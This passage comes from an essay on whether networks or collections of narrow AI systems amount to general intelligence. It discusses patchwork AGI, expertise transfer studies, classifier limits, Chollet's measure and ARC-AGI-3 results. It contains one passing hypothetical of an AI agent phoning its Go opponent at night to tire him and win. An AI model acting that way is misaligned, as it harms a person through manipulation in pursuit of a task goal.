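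In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues suggest that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of AI agents, none of which is AGI by itself. They define AGI as a general-purpose system that can do any task people routinely do, so they apply the human-breadth criterion to a network. AGI in this form would be a "state of affairs" rather than an entity.

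For example, four agents can together produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. Agent A plans the work and asks agent B to search for news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary.

Tomašev and colleagues give an economic reason to expect such networks. The best model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper and more specialised agents and need some way to coordinate them. A network might become general gradually as it gained skills, or suddenly when somebody introduced a better coordinator. It might not need a coordinator if agents could find each other and buy the skills they lacked.

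It would be hard to tell when a group of specialists had become a general intelligence, since there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. The first condition is easy to meet, since a calculator and a spell-checker together can correct an invoice that neither could correct alone. Almost all the difficulty is in deciding how wide the range must be.

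The patchwork also has different members from Minsky's society. They fall short of AGI but need not be narrow, and Tomašev and colleagues note that they may all be copies of one model. An agent that can break a financial report into parts and assemble the results can probably do the same for a travel plan or a grant application, so by the non-specialisation criterion it may already be general at a low level. If a network of such agents one day covers the human range, that will show that weak general systems can make up for each other's gaps, but not that a large number of narrow systems, such as bird classifiers, can do the same.

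### A mathematician and a pile of calculators

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) rejects the idea that intelligence can consist of accumulated skills. It distinguishes capability, which is success at particular tasks, from intelligence, a more general capacity to learn and to solve problems quickly with little effort. An intelligent person can also easily adapt a method that worked on one problem to another.

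Their main example is the inverse square law, under which a force or signal falls to a quarter of its strength when the distance doubles. Physicists apply this law to gravity, electric charge, sound and light. A calculator also contains efficient methods, but it has no way to detect that two of them are alike or turn one into something new. They write that a gifted mathematician is "not just a vast assemblage of diverse calculators", and is usually quite bad at calculating. Mathematicians do "more with less" by explaining more and more with a few ideas, while a collection of special-purpose skills does "more with more".

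A collection of specialists seems to lack a short method that covers cases nobody listed, and arithmetic shows why this might matter for generality. A table of the products of every pair of three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries, but none for four-digit numbers. Long multiplication can be described on a postcard and works for numbers of any length.

Krakauer and colleagues also describe an experiment in which monkeys and people learned two sets of associations between arbitrary symbols. Both developed a similar pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, by trial and error. People could also develop it within minutes if somebody explained the task. Krakauer and colleagues write that no one has yet demonstrated this effect of instruction in a language model, and they conclude that language models have, at best, capability.

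Their definition combines generality with efficiency, but a machine that could learn almost anything would be general even if it needed a power station to do so. It is also difficult to tell from a system's behaviour whether it does more with less. Researchers trained a network called OthelloGPT only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found signs that it had formed a compact internal model of the board. A later study concluded that this model was closer to a large "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb, which would produce the same moves.

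### An archipelago of experts

In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026), a philosopher at the Australian National University, replies that this standard excludes most human thinking. Kilov argues that people rarely solve problems with elegant principles that apply across subjects. They mostly learn a huge number of specific patterns and look for one that fits. An expert seems flexible because she has seen so many variations that a case that looks new to us is familiar to her.

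He then appeals to consistency. We call human experts intelligent even though their skills are narrow and break down easily, so we should also call an AI system intelligent if it consists of millions of specialised modules, such as one for retinal diseases, one for supply chains and one for legal documents. He calls this an "archipelago of experts" and says it would be a genuine general intelligence, even if no principle connected the modules.

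Kilov quotes Krakauer and colleagues as saying that language models are like "vast assemblages of diverse calculators". Their sentence is about mathematicians, but it fits their view of the models. Kilov's argument depends more on whether human skill is as narrow as he thinks than on this quotation.

### Dividing an army to treat a tumour

His first evidence is a set of experiments that Gick and Holyoak reported in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980). They asked students how a doctor could use rays to destroy a stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would do nothing. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

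Before seeing the problem, the students read a story about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. The roads to it had mines that would explode under a large force, so he split his army into small groups that arrived by different roads at the same time. The problem has the same solution in a different setting.

In one experiment, 27 undergraduates memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones for what seemed to be a memory test. The researchers then gave all of them the tumour problem, but told only 12 that one of the stories might help. Eleven of those 12 solved it, compared with three of the other 15. Two of those three gave partial solutions and said they hadn't thought of using the stories, so probably only one student noticed the connection unprompted. Memory doesn't explain the difference, since both groups recalled about three-quarters of the fortress story.

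In the next experiment, students memorised just one story. They tried the problem without a hint, and then the researchers told them to use the story.

| What the students read | Students | Solved it before the hint | Solved it by the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The fortress story, before the problem | 17 | 41% | 76% |
| The fortress story, between two attempts | 20 | 45% (10% before reading it) | 75% |
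| An unrelated story, between two attempts | 10 | 10% | 10% |

Kilov reports these experiments accurately, and other research supports his main point. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and found that people who read the story but got no hint did no better than people who had never read it. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners often use an example to solve another problem in the same subject, but do so much less often when the problems come from different subjects and look dissimilar.

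However, the results with a hint count against him. The hint contained no medical information and didn't explain how a fortress was like a tumour. Students were bad at noticing the analogy on their own, but most could work it out once they were told to use what they knew about the fortress. If that knowledge had been an isolated pattern about armies, the hint wouldn't have helped, just as a bird classifier's training on robins won't help it recognise a teapot.

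Even this has limits. Gick and Holyoak warned against generalising from a single problem, and Kilov cites a later study in which transfer was harder. Students learned to solve a problem about arranging garden plants, then tried to use the same method on problems about marching bands and packets of biscuits. Only 50–68% succeeded, even when the researchers told them which numbers corresponded.

### Surgeons, radiologists and chess players

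The students were beginners, so Kilov turns to experts. He cites a study in which surgeons' results on a simulator for keyhole surgery were unrelated to their years of practice or the number of keyhole operations they had done. Only previous experience with that simulator made a difference. In another study he cites, expert radiologists were no better than other people at finding Wally (Waldo in America) in a crowded picture, although they spend their working lives searching images. Chess experts remember positions from real games much better than beginners do, but most of this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random.

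These findings show that expertise transfers poorly, but the surgical one is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulator may have been a bad imitation of surgery. Another study Kilov cites found that simulator scores poorly predicted performance with patients, which fits that explanation as well as his own. The first study also compared surgeons with other surgeons, so it doesn't show how much better they were than people who had never operated.

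All three findings are about how much of their advantage experts keep outside their own field. Even experts who lose that advantage still have ordinary human ability. A radiologist can still look for Wally, and a chess master faced with a random position can still remember some of it. A narrow program has no such ability to fall back on, so one that detects lung tumours can't look for Wally at all. The archipelago of specialists has equivalents of the experts' skills, but not of their ordinary ability.

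Kilov's best example of rigid expertise is a study of bridge players, in which experts had more trouble than novices when researchers changed the rules arbitrarily. But the experts were learning the new version of the game from a description, while a program with the usual rules built in would have needed a programmer to change them.

### One brain and many possible careers

Kilov also explains why expertise becomes narrow. As the standard rises, fewer responses are good enough, so the skills behind them have to become more specialised. Magnus Carlsen could play any opening against a weak opponent and still win, but only a few would work against someone nearly as good as him. A specialised skill is like a corkscrew, which opens wine better than a pocketknife does but is useless for almost everything else.

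This explanation of what it takes to reach a high level is convincing, but it doesn't address how many different things a person could have become good at. Suppose somebody could learn any of a thousand professions, each of which takes ten years to master. By 60 she might have mastered four. Tests would show four narrow skills that hardly help each other, and they would show the same for a machine built with those four skills and no ability to learn. The tests of expertise that Kilov cites can't distinguish the person from the machine, but asking both to start learning a fifth profession would.

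So Kilov's comparison leaves out the ability to learn. We call people generally intelligent mainly because they can become surgeons, accountants or bridge players, and much less because of how a trained surgeon operates. By the same standard, an archipelago of specialists is generally intelligent only if it can add new specialisms by itself, as people do and as Drexler's services would. If it can, I think Kilov is right that we should call it general, even if each specialism is brittle.

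He could reply that learning just adds more specialised knowledge. He accepts that people can apply abstract ideas in new fields, but says they usually do so by collecting knowledge specific to each field. That may be true, but something has to collect the knowledge in surgery, bridge and tax law. It might be one general mechanism or, as Cosmides and Tooby would expect, many specialised ones working together.

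The online essay *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* contrasts a mind that uses a few universal methods with one that consists of many narrow ones, and research on face recognition provides some evidence for both. The essay favours the second for perception, partly because damage to one area of an adult's brain can destroy the ability to recognise faces but not objects. But it also describes how this specialisation develops: at six months, babies can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, and by nine months they are better with human faces. In people born blind, areas that normally handle vision take on other work, such as reading Braille. The adult brain contains specialists, but learning shapes many of them.

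The essay also allows for a mind that creates narrow methods as it needs them. This version of the view mostly agrees with the non-specialisation criterion, because the mind itself isn't tied to any particular task.

Kilov's account of creativity has a similar result. He argues that scientists and artists succeed by producing many ideas without knowing which are good, then keeping the best, so a run of discoveries may be largely luck. If 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, he writes, about ten will get at least 15 heads. The correct number is about 207, which helps his case. But producing many ideas and keeping the best works in physics, painting and cookery, even though judging the ideas takes knowledge of the field. If Kilov is right about creativity, people have at least one general method.

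### What counts as one system

In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. He had beaten the same opponent 4–0 a month earlier, but this time he drew 3–3. Kilov uses the match to show how much of Kasparov's superiority came from calculation, which the computers now did for both sides. The match also shows that a result can belong to a player and a computer together, so the draw does not mean that the opponent had become as good as Kasparov at chess.

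The AGI Society's warning about the Navier–Stokes proof rests on the same point. The point is clear enough when the systems are separate models, but where one model ends is less clear. Astra got the higher of its two scores on the newest ARC-AGI test with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Which score someone credits to Astra will depend on whether they regard the adapter as part of it.

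The number of specialised parts doesn't determine whether something is one system or many. Drexler describes a translation model that contains thousands of small "expert" networks and a component that picks several of them for each piece of a sentence. The experts developed their specialities during training. Hardly anyone would call this model thousands of separate systems.

A better test is whether the parts can use each other's knowledge. The general agent that rang its Go opponent in the middle of the night had to combine facts about Go, sleep and telephones in one plan. If somebody installed a Go program, a program with information about sleep and a program that makes phone calls on the same computer, it would hold all that knowledge but wouldn't make the call, because no part of it would connect a tired opponent with a better chance of winning. For networks of agents, Tomašev and colleagues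 similarly suggest looking for stable groups that exchange a lot of information.

Specialists can cooperate closely without forming a single agent. Drexler points out that services which compete or check each other's work don't act like one agent with one set of goals, but he still calls their combined abilities general intelligence. A national economy can build bridges, cure diseases and write operas, but we don't usually think of it as having a mind. An economy has general intelligence if the term means a range of available abilities, and a group of specialists might too. But if the term means a mind that can use everything it knows on a problem, collecting the abilities isn't enough.

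It also matters which people we count as part of the system. Tomašev and colleagues accept that including human experts makes the idea of a patchwork AGI almost trivial, so they would allow people to do only narrow jobs, while AI agents set the goals and coordinate the work. If engineers have to notice each gap in Kilov's modules and build a new module to fill it, then the system that can take on new tasks also includes the engineers, and organisations of people were already general in that way long before computers existed.

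## Why more categories do not make a classifier general

Just as engineers would have to fill the gaps in Kilov's modules, they have to write a single classifier's list of categories and collect and label the examples. Even if generality comes in degrees and grows with range, whether each added category makes the classifier slightly more general depends on what else changes when the list gets longer.

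### From 1,000 categories to a million

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. Its best-known version has 1,000 categories, including over a hundred dog breeds, with about 1,280 training photographs per category. The full collection has roughly 21,000 categories. Suppose a company trains a classifier with a million categories.

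Each of a classifier's answers carries more information when it has more categories to choose from. Picking one of N equally likely categories takes log₂ N bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer.

| Categories | Bits per answer | Photographs needed at 1,280 per category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.28 million |
| 21,000 | 14 | 27 million |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 1.28 billion |

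Expanding an image classifier from 1,000 categories to a million only doubles the information in each answer, and little else about the program has to change. A typical classifier reduces each photograph to a row of perhaps 2,048 numbers, and its last layer turns that row into one score per category. The expansion enlarges that layer from about two million adjustable numbers to two billion, but the input is still a photograph, and the output is still one entry from a list that somebody wrote in advance. Somebody has to add any missing category and find pictures of it. One person labelling a photograph every two seconds, day and night, would need about 80 years to prepare the examples for a million categories.

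The classifier also has no goal and makes no plans. It doesn't request another photograph if one is blurred, and it never selects its next input.

An engineer could extend the program to other tasks by adding categories. To make it count, she could replace "heron" with "one heron", "two herons" and so on. But if a picture has five places, each of which can hold any of 1,000 kinds of object, a separate category for every possible scene would mean 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, categories. Even one example of each would probably require far more photographs than people have ever taken. A person can describe such a scene without having seen that combination before, by putting together the words for the objects. Many problems could be recast as choosing from a long enough list, but for most of them nobody could write the list or collect the examples.

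The number of categories is also a poor guide to a task's difficulty. A Go program chooses each move from at most 361 points and a pass, so its choice can be encoded in fewer than nine bits. Saying whether a mathematical statement is true takes only one bit, yet mathematicians have worked on some of these questions for centuries.

Training on more categories usually makes a network easier to adapt to new tasks, which can look like generality. Networks trained on the full ImageNet usually make a better starting point for other visual tasks, such as spotting tree diseases, than networks trained on 1,000 categories, so engineers need fewer new photographs. This effect, called transfer, is the best reason to think that more categories add something. But the larger classifier is still narrow, because engineers have to choose each new task, label photographs of diseased trees and retrain the network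 to make another narrow system.

### Inputs that belong to no category

Every list of categories leaves something out, so a classifier trained on a closed list can receive an input that belongs to none of them. Researchers call this the open-set problem. The bird program that labels a teapot as a bird has this problem, and it may give that label with high confidence because of how most classifiers turn scores into probabilities.

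Suppose a program has three categories, and a photograph scores 4 for robin, 1 for heron and 0 for stork. The usual formula, called softmax, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Robin gets 93.6%, heron 4.7% and stork 1.7%. A photograph of a teapot fits all three categories badly and scores ten points lower in each, at −6, −9 and −10. Softmax gives it the same percentages, because they depend only on the differences between the scores. The percentages must add up to 100% over the listed categories, so a picture can get 93.6% for robin because robin fits much better than the other two, even when the picture probably doesn't show a robin.

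Forbus, in *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective*, notes that inputs unlike the training data can produce arbitrarily wrong answers. He cites a 2015 experiment in which neural networks confidently classified images that look like random noise to people as everyday objects. He points out that human visual illusions are nothing like these errors.

The makers can partly fix this by having the program reject any picture whose raw scores are all low, but a strict cut-off will reject unusual robins and a lenient one will accept teapots. They can also add a category for "none of these", but it needs examples of everything that isn't a bird. If they fill it with teapots and tractors, the program may learn to reject crockery and vehicles and still label a butterfly as a robin.

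Adding categories makes the problem rarer. A classifier with a million categories probably has one for teapots, and most everyday photographs would show something it covers. But manufacturers keep inventing products and biologists keep describing new species, so the list of categories goes out of date unless somebody maintains it.

A classifier that detected every input outside its listed categories would still be no more general. A birdwatcher who sees an unfamiliar bird can note its curved bill, guess its family and recognise it the next day after seeing it only once. The classifier can only label the bird "unlisted", as it would any other input outside its categories, such as a teapot.

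### Categories that the user types in

In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, an image classifier whose users name the categories themselves. In CLIP, one neural network turns a picture into a row of numbers, and another turns a piece of text into a row of the same length. OpenAI trained both on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, adjusting them until each picture's numbers resembled those of its own caption more than those of other captions. To sort bird photographs, a user types "a photo of a heron", "a photo of a stork" and so on, and CLIP picks the text that best matches each picture.

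Adding a category to CLIP takes a few seconds of typing and no photographs. CLIP classified 76% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples. That roughly matched ResNet-50, an earlier network trained on all of them. So a classifier doesn't need a fixed list of categories or new training data for each one it adds.

CLIP is harder to classify as narrow than the bird program is. Users can ask it to sort pictures by the activity they show or by the country where they were probably taken, and its makers didn't have to prepare a list of categories for either task. Under the definition of a narrow system, this counts as taking on new tasks without retraining.

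CLIP is broader than an ImageNet classifier, but all these tasks consist of matching images to text. It was poor at counting objects, and it can't explain a match or act on one. When researchers stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. It still has the open-set problem, because it picks the best match among the texts it is given. If a user types only the names of birds, it will label the teapot as a bird. The open list also depends on the captions in the training data, so typing the name of a species that biologists named after training won't help.

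### A classifier that picks the next token

A large language model is also a classifier in the strict sense. Its input is text, and its categories are tokens, the words and pieces of words in a fixed vocabulary. The model gives each token a probability of coming next, usually with the same softmax formula that image classifiers use. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, specifying one takes about 17 bits, and the model has a tenth as many categories as the classifier with a million kinds of object.

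The important difference is that the software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again. With a vocabulary of V tokens, n rounds can produce Vⁿ different sequences. For 100,000 tokens and 100 rounds, that is 10⁵⁰⁰. Nobody has to list these sequences or find an example of each. The vocabulary is closed, but it normally includes single letters and digits, so the sequences can spell words that nobody has ever used. An ImageNet classifier can't work this way because it takes in photographs and puts out labels, which it can't use as input.

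Feeding the output back also lets a model use its own intermediate results, though it still only chooses tokens from a list. To multiply two long numbers, it can write out the partial products and then add them up. It can draft a plan, find a mistake in it and continue from there.

But the number of possible sequences does not by itself show that a system is general. A program that picks tokens at random can produce any of the 10⁵⁰⁰ sequences, including any correct proof that fits into 100 tokens, yet it is not good at any task. Old mobile phones also suggested words one at a time from a fixed list, and people who kept tapping the suggestions got nonsense.

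So whether a system is narrow or general doesn't depend on whether it has the form of a classifier or on how many categories it has. A language model may be general because of the sequences it produces in response to different texts, especially texts that describe tasks it wasn't trained on.

### Buying skill with data

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that when developers know a task in advance, a system's skill at it is often evidence of the developers' intelligence rather than the system's. This is a more fundamental reason to ignore how many categories a classifier can recognise.

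One of the two ways developers can give a program skill is to build in their own knowledge, as the makers of Deep Blue did. If an engineer works out how to solve one question on an intelligence test and writes a program that applies her solution, the program will answer that question correctly, but she will have done all the thinking. Chollet compares such a program to the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

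The other way is to add training data. A bird program could store every labelled photograph it receives and give each new picture the label of the most similar stored one. It would make many mistakes with a few thousand photographs but become excellent with billions, because almost any new picture would closely resemble a stored one. The rule for judging similarity would stay the same, so the program would be no better at handling anything unlike its stored pictures. Chollet uses a program of this type to show that unlimited data can "solve" any video game without any improvement in the ability to generalise. Adding categories increases skill in the same way, with each new category requiring another 1,280 photographs.

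His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's 100-odd characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it. Forbus similarly estimates that a person would have to live for about 6,800 years to see as much Go as AlphaGo did.

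Skill at a game, like passing the bar exam, is better evidence of general intelligence in a person than in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that are useful for many other things.

Chollet ranks systems by how far they can go beyond what they have met before. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game doesn't generalise at all, since nothing in the game can be new to it. A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs shows local generalisation, because the pictures are new but the task isn't, and a classifier with a million categories is still at this level. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would show broad generalisation. Extreme generalisation, the highest level, means coping with entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

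The same argument applies to AI benchmarks. Many researchers had responded to narrow benchmarks by combining them into batteries of tasks. Chollet objected that developers still knew all the tasks beforehand and could prepare a system for each one, so a longer battery measured more skills but still did not measure generality. A test of generality needs tasks that are new to both the system and the people who built it.

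In his 2019 paper, Chollet thought the evidence showed that deep learning models resembled the program that looks up similar examples, though he allowed that later methods might generalise better. That view is now outdated, because language models have since learned unfamiliar tasks from a few examples in a conversation, which a simple lookup of similar cases would not explain. His point about what a score proves doesn't depend on that view.

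### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far it had to go beyond that practice. His formula, in slightly simplified notation, is

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × G / (P + E) ]

where the sum runs over the training histories C that bring the system up to the required skill.

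- The **scope** is the set of tasks over which the formula takes the average.
- θ is the skill that counts as having solved a task, and ω is the value we place on solving it.
- Pr(C) is the probability of a particular training history. A system that reaches the required skill only half the time loses half the credit.
- P stands for **priors**, the relevant information in the system before it begins to learn the task.
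- E stands for **experience**, the relevant information it receives during training that is still new to it. If a slow learner needs to see something ten times, each repetition that still teaches it something counts.
- G is the **generalisation difficulty**, which measures how much of the solution neither the original system nor the simplest program that fits the training examples provides.

Chollet measures P, E and G with Kolmogorov complexity, which Legg and Hutter also used, and expresses all three as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose this program is 1,000 bits long. A learner starts with 200 relevant bits and gets 400 more from practice, which leaves 400 bits that neither source supplies. Then P is 0.2, E is 0.4 and G is 0.4. The table compares this learner with three others, assuming that all four reach the required skill and that ω and θ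 are both 1.

| How the system came to solve the task | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its makers built in the solution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its training examples covered every case | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It learned quickly from a few examples | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| It learned slowly from the same kind of examples | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.33 |

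All four systems solve the task equally well, so an ordinary exam would give them the same mark. The first two score zero because they never had to handle anything their makers or training hadn't covered. A million-category classifier trained on enough photographs is close to the system in the second row.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, for the same reason nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's. Chollet hopes the formula will be useful but doesn't present it as the one true definition. One of the two speakers in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) reasonably doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one way to show intelligence. The formula does not easily account for a mathematician who learned algebra slowly and later proved a great theorem.

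The formula also doesn't specify how wide the scope should be. A system that learned any flower-sorting task from two examples would score very well over a scope that contained only flower-sorting tasks. Chollet recommends the range of tasks that matter to people, and says a human frame of reference is necessary because we can't meaningfully assess any other. He therefore partly accepts both views, since he measures learning, as the non-specialisation criterion suggests, but over the human range of tasks.

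### Games without instructions

Chollet's ARC puzzles are an attempt to put this into practice. Since nobody can calculate priors, Chollet tries to hold them constant by relying only on knowledge that people seem to have from infancy. This includes the ideas that objects persist and move as wholes and that some things pursue goals, as well as a grasp of small numbers and simple geometry. The puzzles avoid language and acquired symbols such as arrows.

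The first two editions of the ARC benchmark used still grids. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2025* that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private part of the second edition. They thought AI reasoning still depended on how well a model's knowledge covered a subject, and warned that this created new ways for benchmarks to leak into training.

The third edition replaced the grids with small games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, describes turn-based games that come with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game behaves and plan a series of moves. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trying moves at random scores poorly even if it eventually works. People could solve all the games, while the leading AI systems scored below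 1% in March 2026.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two setups. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and it scored 62.7%. The second setup preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories so that it could keep using them, and Astra scored 99.9%.

The two figures also come from different settings for how much the model reasons before acting. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 98.6% in the second. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7% in the second setup with reasoning set to "none", 34 points above its best standard score. TNW also corrected its earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a score from the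 standard setup.

OpenAI had already found that forgetting explained part of the older model's poor result. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under official conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning. A person who lost her memory before each move and had only a few of her own notes would play badly too, and we wouldn't conclude that she couldn't learn games.

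Later models have done slightly better, but the gap between the setups remains. ARC Prize's November results table lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra gets 70.3%. Gemini 4 Argon drops from 97.5% to 49.8% without the special setup.

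These results bear on whether a classifier must be narrow, because Astra chooses tokens from a list and still worked out the rules of games that came with no explanation. Its notes recorded objects, positions and planned moves in a compact shorthand it had made up. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry in which the mechanism is easier to see. The entry uses a freely available language model with no training on the test games, and it scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. It tries a few actions, writes down which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out, and later gives those files back to the model as input. All of its learning about a game takes place in this text.

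It is harder to say how much of such a score is due to the designers. Frieder attributes the result to many choices about design and training, with no single decisive component, and people had to make those choices. But the choices concerned how to play unfamiliar games in general, and the system had to learn the rules of each particular game by playing it.

Astra also needed fewer actions than people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. In the setup that kept its reasoning, Astra beat that median on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. This is a strong result because the median excludes everyone who failed the level. The organisers had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even once machines could finish the games.

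In Chollet's formula, the number of actions measures experience, and Astra needed little of it. But the formula divides by experience and priors together, and nobody has measured Astra's priors. For a model tested after training, everything it learned during training counts as a prior. That probably includes a great deal about puzzle games, and OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar ones. Chollet wrote in 2019 that such a test shouldn't be applied to systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. The people in the sample had presumably played games before too, so prior knowledge probably affected both sides of the comparison. The result shows that Astra can learn unfamiliar games of this kind from very little practice, but not how much of that ability comes from its training.

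ARC Prize doesn't treat Astra's score as proof of AGI, and it said before the results came in that even a perfect score wouldn't be proof. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games cover a small part of that range. Unlike running a school or nursing a patient, each game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. The organisers also think that an AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, which no model has yet done.

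A sceptic could complain that the organisers make a new test whenever machines pass the old one. They are planning a fourth edition for early 2027, which Faisal describes as a test of inventing new ideas. After OpenAI's o3 model did well on the first edition, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that either the success was evidence of intelligence or the test was less suitable for measuring intelligence than people had thought. New editions are reasonable if the tests are meant to find what machines still can't learn, which is how the organisers describe their purpose. But they also mean that no single edition can establish that a system is general.

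### When the known tasks are all anyone wants

Many people who use AI don't care whether it learned a skill efficiently. If a hospital wants a program to find fractures in X-rays, all that matters is whether it finds them. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure if, and only if, the task as originally specified is all that anyone wants from the system.

People are paid to do a large but finite number of tasks, and AI companies can afford a great deal of training data. If they trained a system to do every one of those tasks, it could do all existing work. People could lose their jobs to it even though it scored zero on Chollet's formula.

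Most jobs combine many tasks, so small gaps in a system's abilities matter a lot. Suppose a system has mastered 99% of all tasks, and each job consists of 100 tasks drawn at random. The chance that it can do every task in a given job is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real jobs aren't random collections, and workers can pass tasks they can't do to someone else, but the calculation shows why a system that has mastered a very long list of tasks can still be unable to complete most jobs.

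Current models still have gaps. The AGI Society lists scores that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, which range from 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems to 72.6% on using a computer and lower on some other work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the group's own index of capabilities, met the standard it sets for its employees. These gaps are evidence against the view that the list is already long enough, but not against the view that a long enough list would suffice.

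The more basic difficulty is that the list of tasks changes. New laws, products and diseases create tasks that have no examples yet, and a system with a fixed set of skills, however large, leaves the first cases to people.

Aguilera Briones argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that three well-known definitions of AGI measure different things. *Levels of AGI* measures performance, the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues measures a profile of human abilities, and Chollet's measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim that AI systems were already AGI held up only under a performance-based definition. The practical argument is a good reason to care about performance, but it doesn't make performance evidence of learning.

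The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside. If a company retrains its system every few weeks to add whatever its customers have started to ask for, the system will seem to them to keep acquiring skills. They will notice the difference only when they need a new task done before the next update.

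## What different ways of combining narrow systems can produce

A company could combine many narrow systems instead of retraining one on more tasks. The number of systems is a poor guide to what the combination can do. Depending on how the company connects them, 500 small programs might make one good bird sorter, an app with 500 functions or a machine that adds any two 19-digit numbers.

### Five hundred votes on one question

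The simplest way to combine classifiers is to give them all the same question and count their votes. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a method that produces classifiers only slightly better than guessing could always be used to build one that is almost never wrong. Robert Schapire proved in 1989 that it could, and in 1995 he and Yoav Freund introduced a practical version called AdaBoost. *Advances in Boosting* (Schapire, 2013) explains how this technique, known as boosting, works.

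Suppose a program has to learn to tell herons from storks from ten labelled photographs, which all count equally at first. A weak classifier that uses only leg colour gets six right. AdaBoost then gives more weight to the four it got wrong and less to the other six, so that each group makes up half the total. Each misclassified photograph now counts for 12.5% and each of the others for 8.3%. Leg colour does no better than chance on the reweighted photographs, so the next classifier has to use another feature, such as the shape of the neck in flight.

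After many rounds the classifiers vote, and the better ones have larger votes. If a classifier got a weighted share ε of the examples wrong, its vote has a weight of

α = ½ ln((1 − ε) / ε)

The leg-colour classifier has an ε of 0.4, which gives it a vote of 0.20, while a classifier with an ε of 0.1 would have a vote of 1.10.

If every classifier is right on at least ½ + γ of the weighted examples, then after T rounds the combined vote is wrong on at most this share of the training examples:

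exp(−2γ²T)

With a γ of 0.1, each classifier is right at least 60% of the time. The bound on the training error is 13.5% after 100 rounds, 0.7% after 250 and about 0.005% after 500. In a training set of 20,000 photographs, 0.005% is about 0.9 of a mistake, so there are none after 500 rounds.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the error of a majority vote among 500 people who are each right 60% of the time, if their mistakes are unrelated. Classifiers trained on the same photographs tend to make the same mistakes, and the reweighting makes up for this.

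The bound covers only the photographs that the program trained on. For new ones, *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (2026) proves that the error depends mainly on

d ln(nγ² / d) / (nγ²)

where n is the number of training examples and d measures how flexible the weak classifiers are. If d is 10 and γ is 0.1, this comes to 4.6% for 100,000 examples and 0.7% for a million, apart from a constant factor. The number of voters doesn't appear in the formula, so adding voters is no substitute for adding examples.

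Boosting combines weak classifiers to improve a system's performance at a task, but it doesn't widen the range of tasks the system can do. Schapire describes a telephone help desk at AT&T that used boosting to work out what callers wanted. Each weak classifier only checked whether a certain word or short phrase was present, and together they assigned the call to one of a fixed set of requests, such as asking about prices or asking for a sales agent. Their combined vote could be far more accurate than any single classifier, but it couldn't recognise a request that wasn't on the list.

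### Specialists behind a dispatcher

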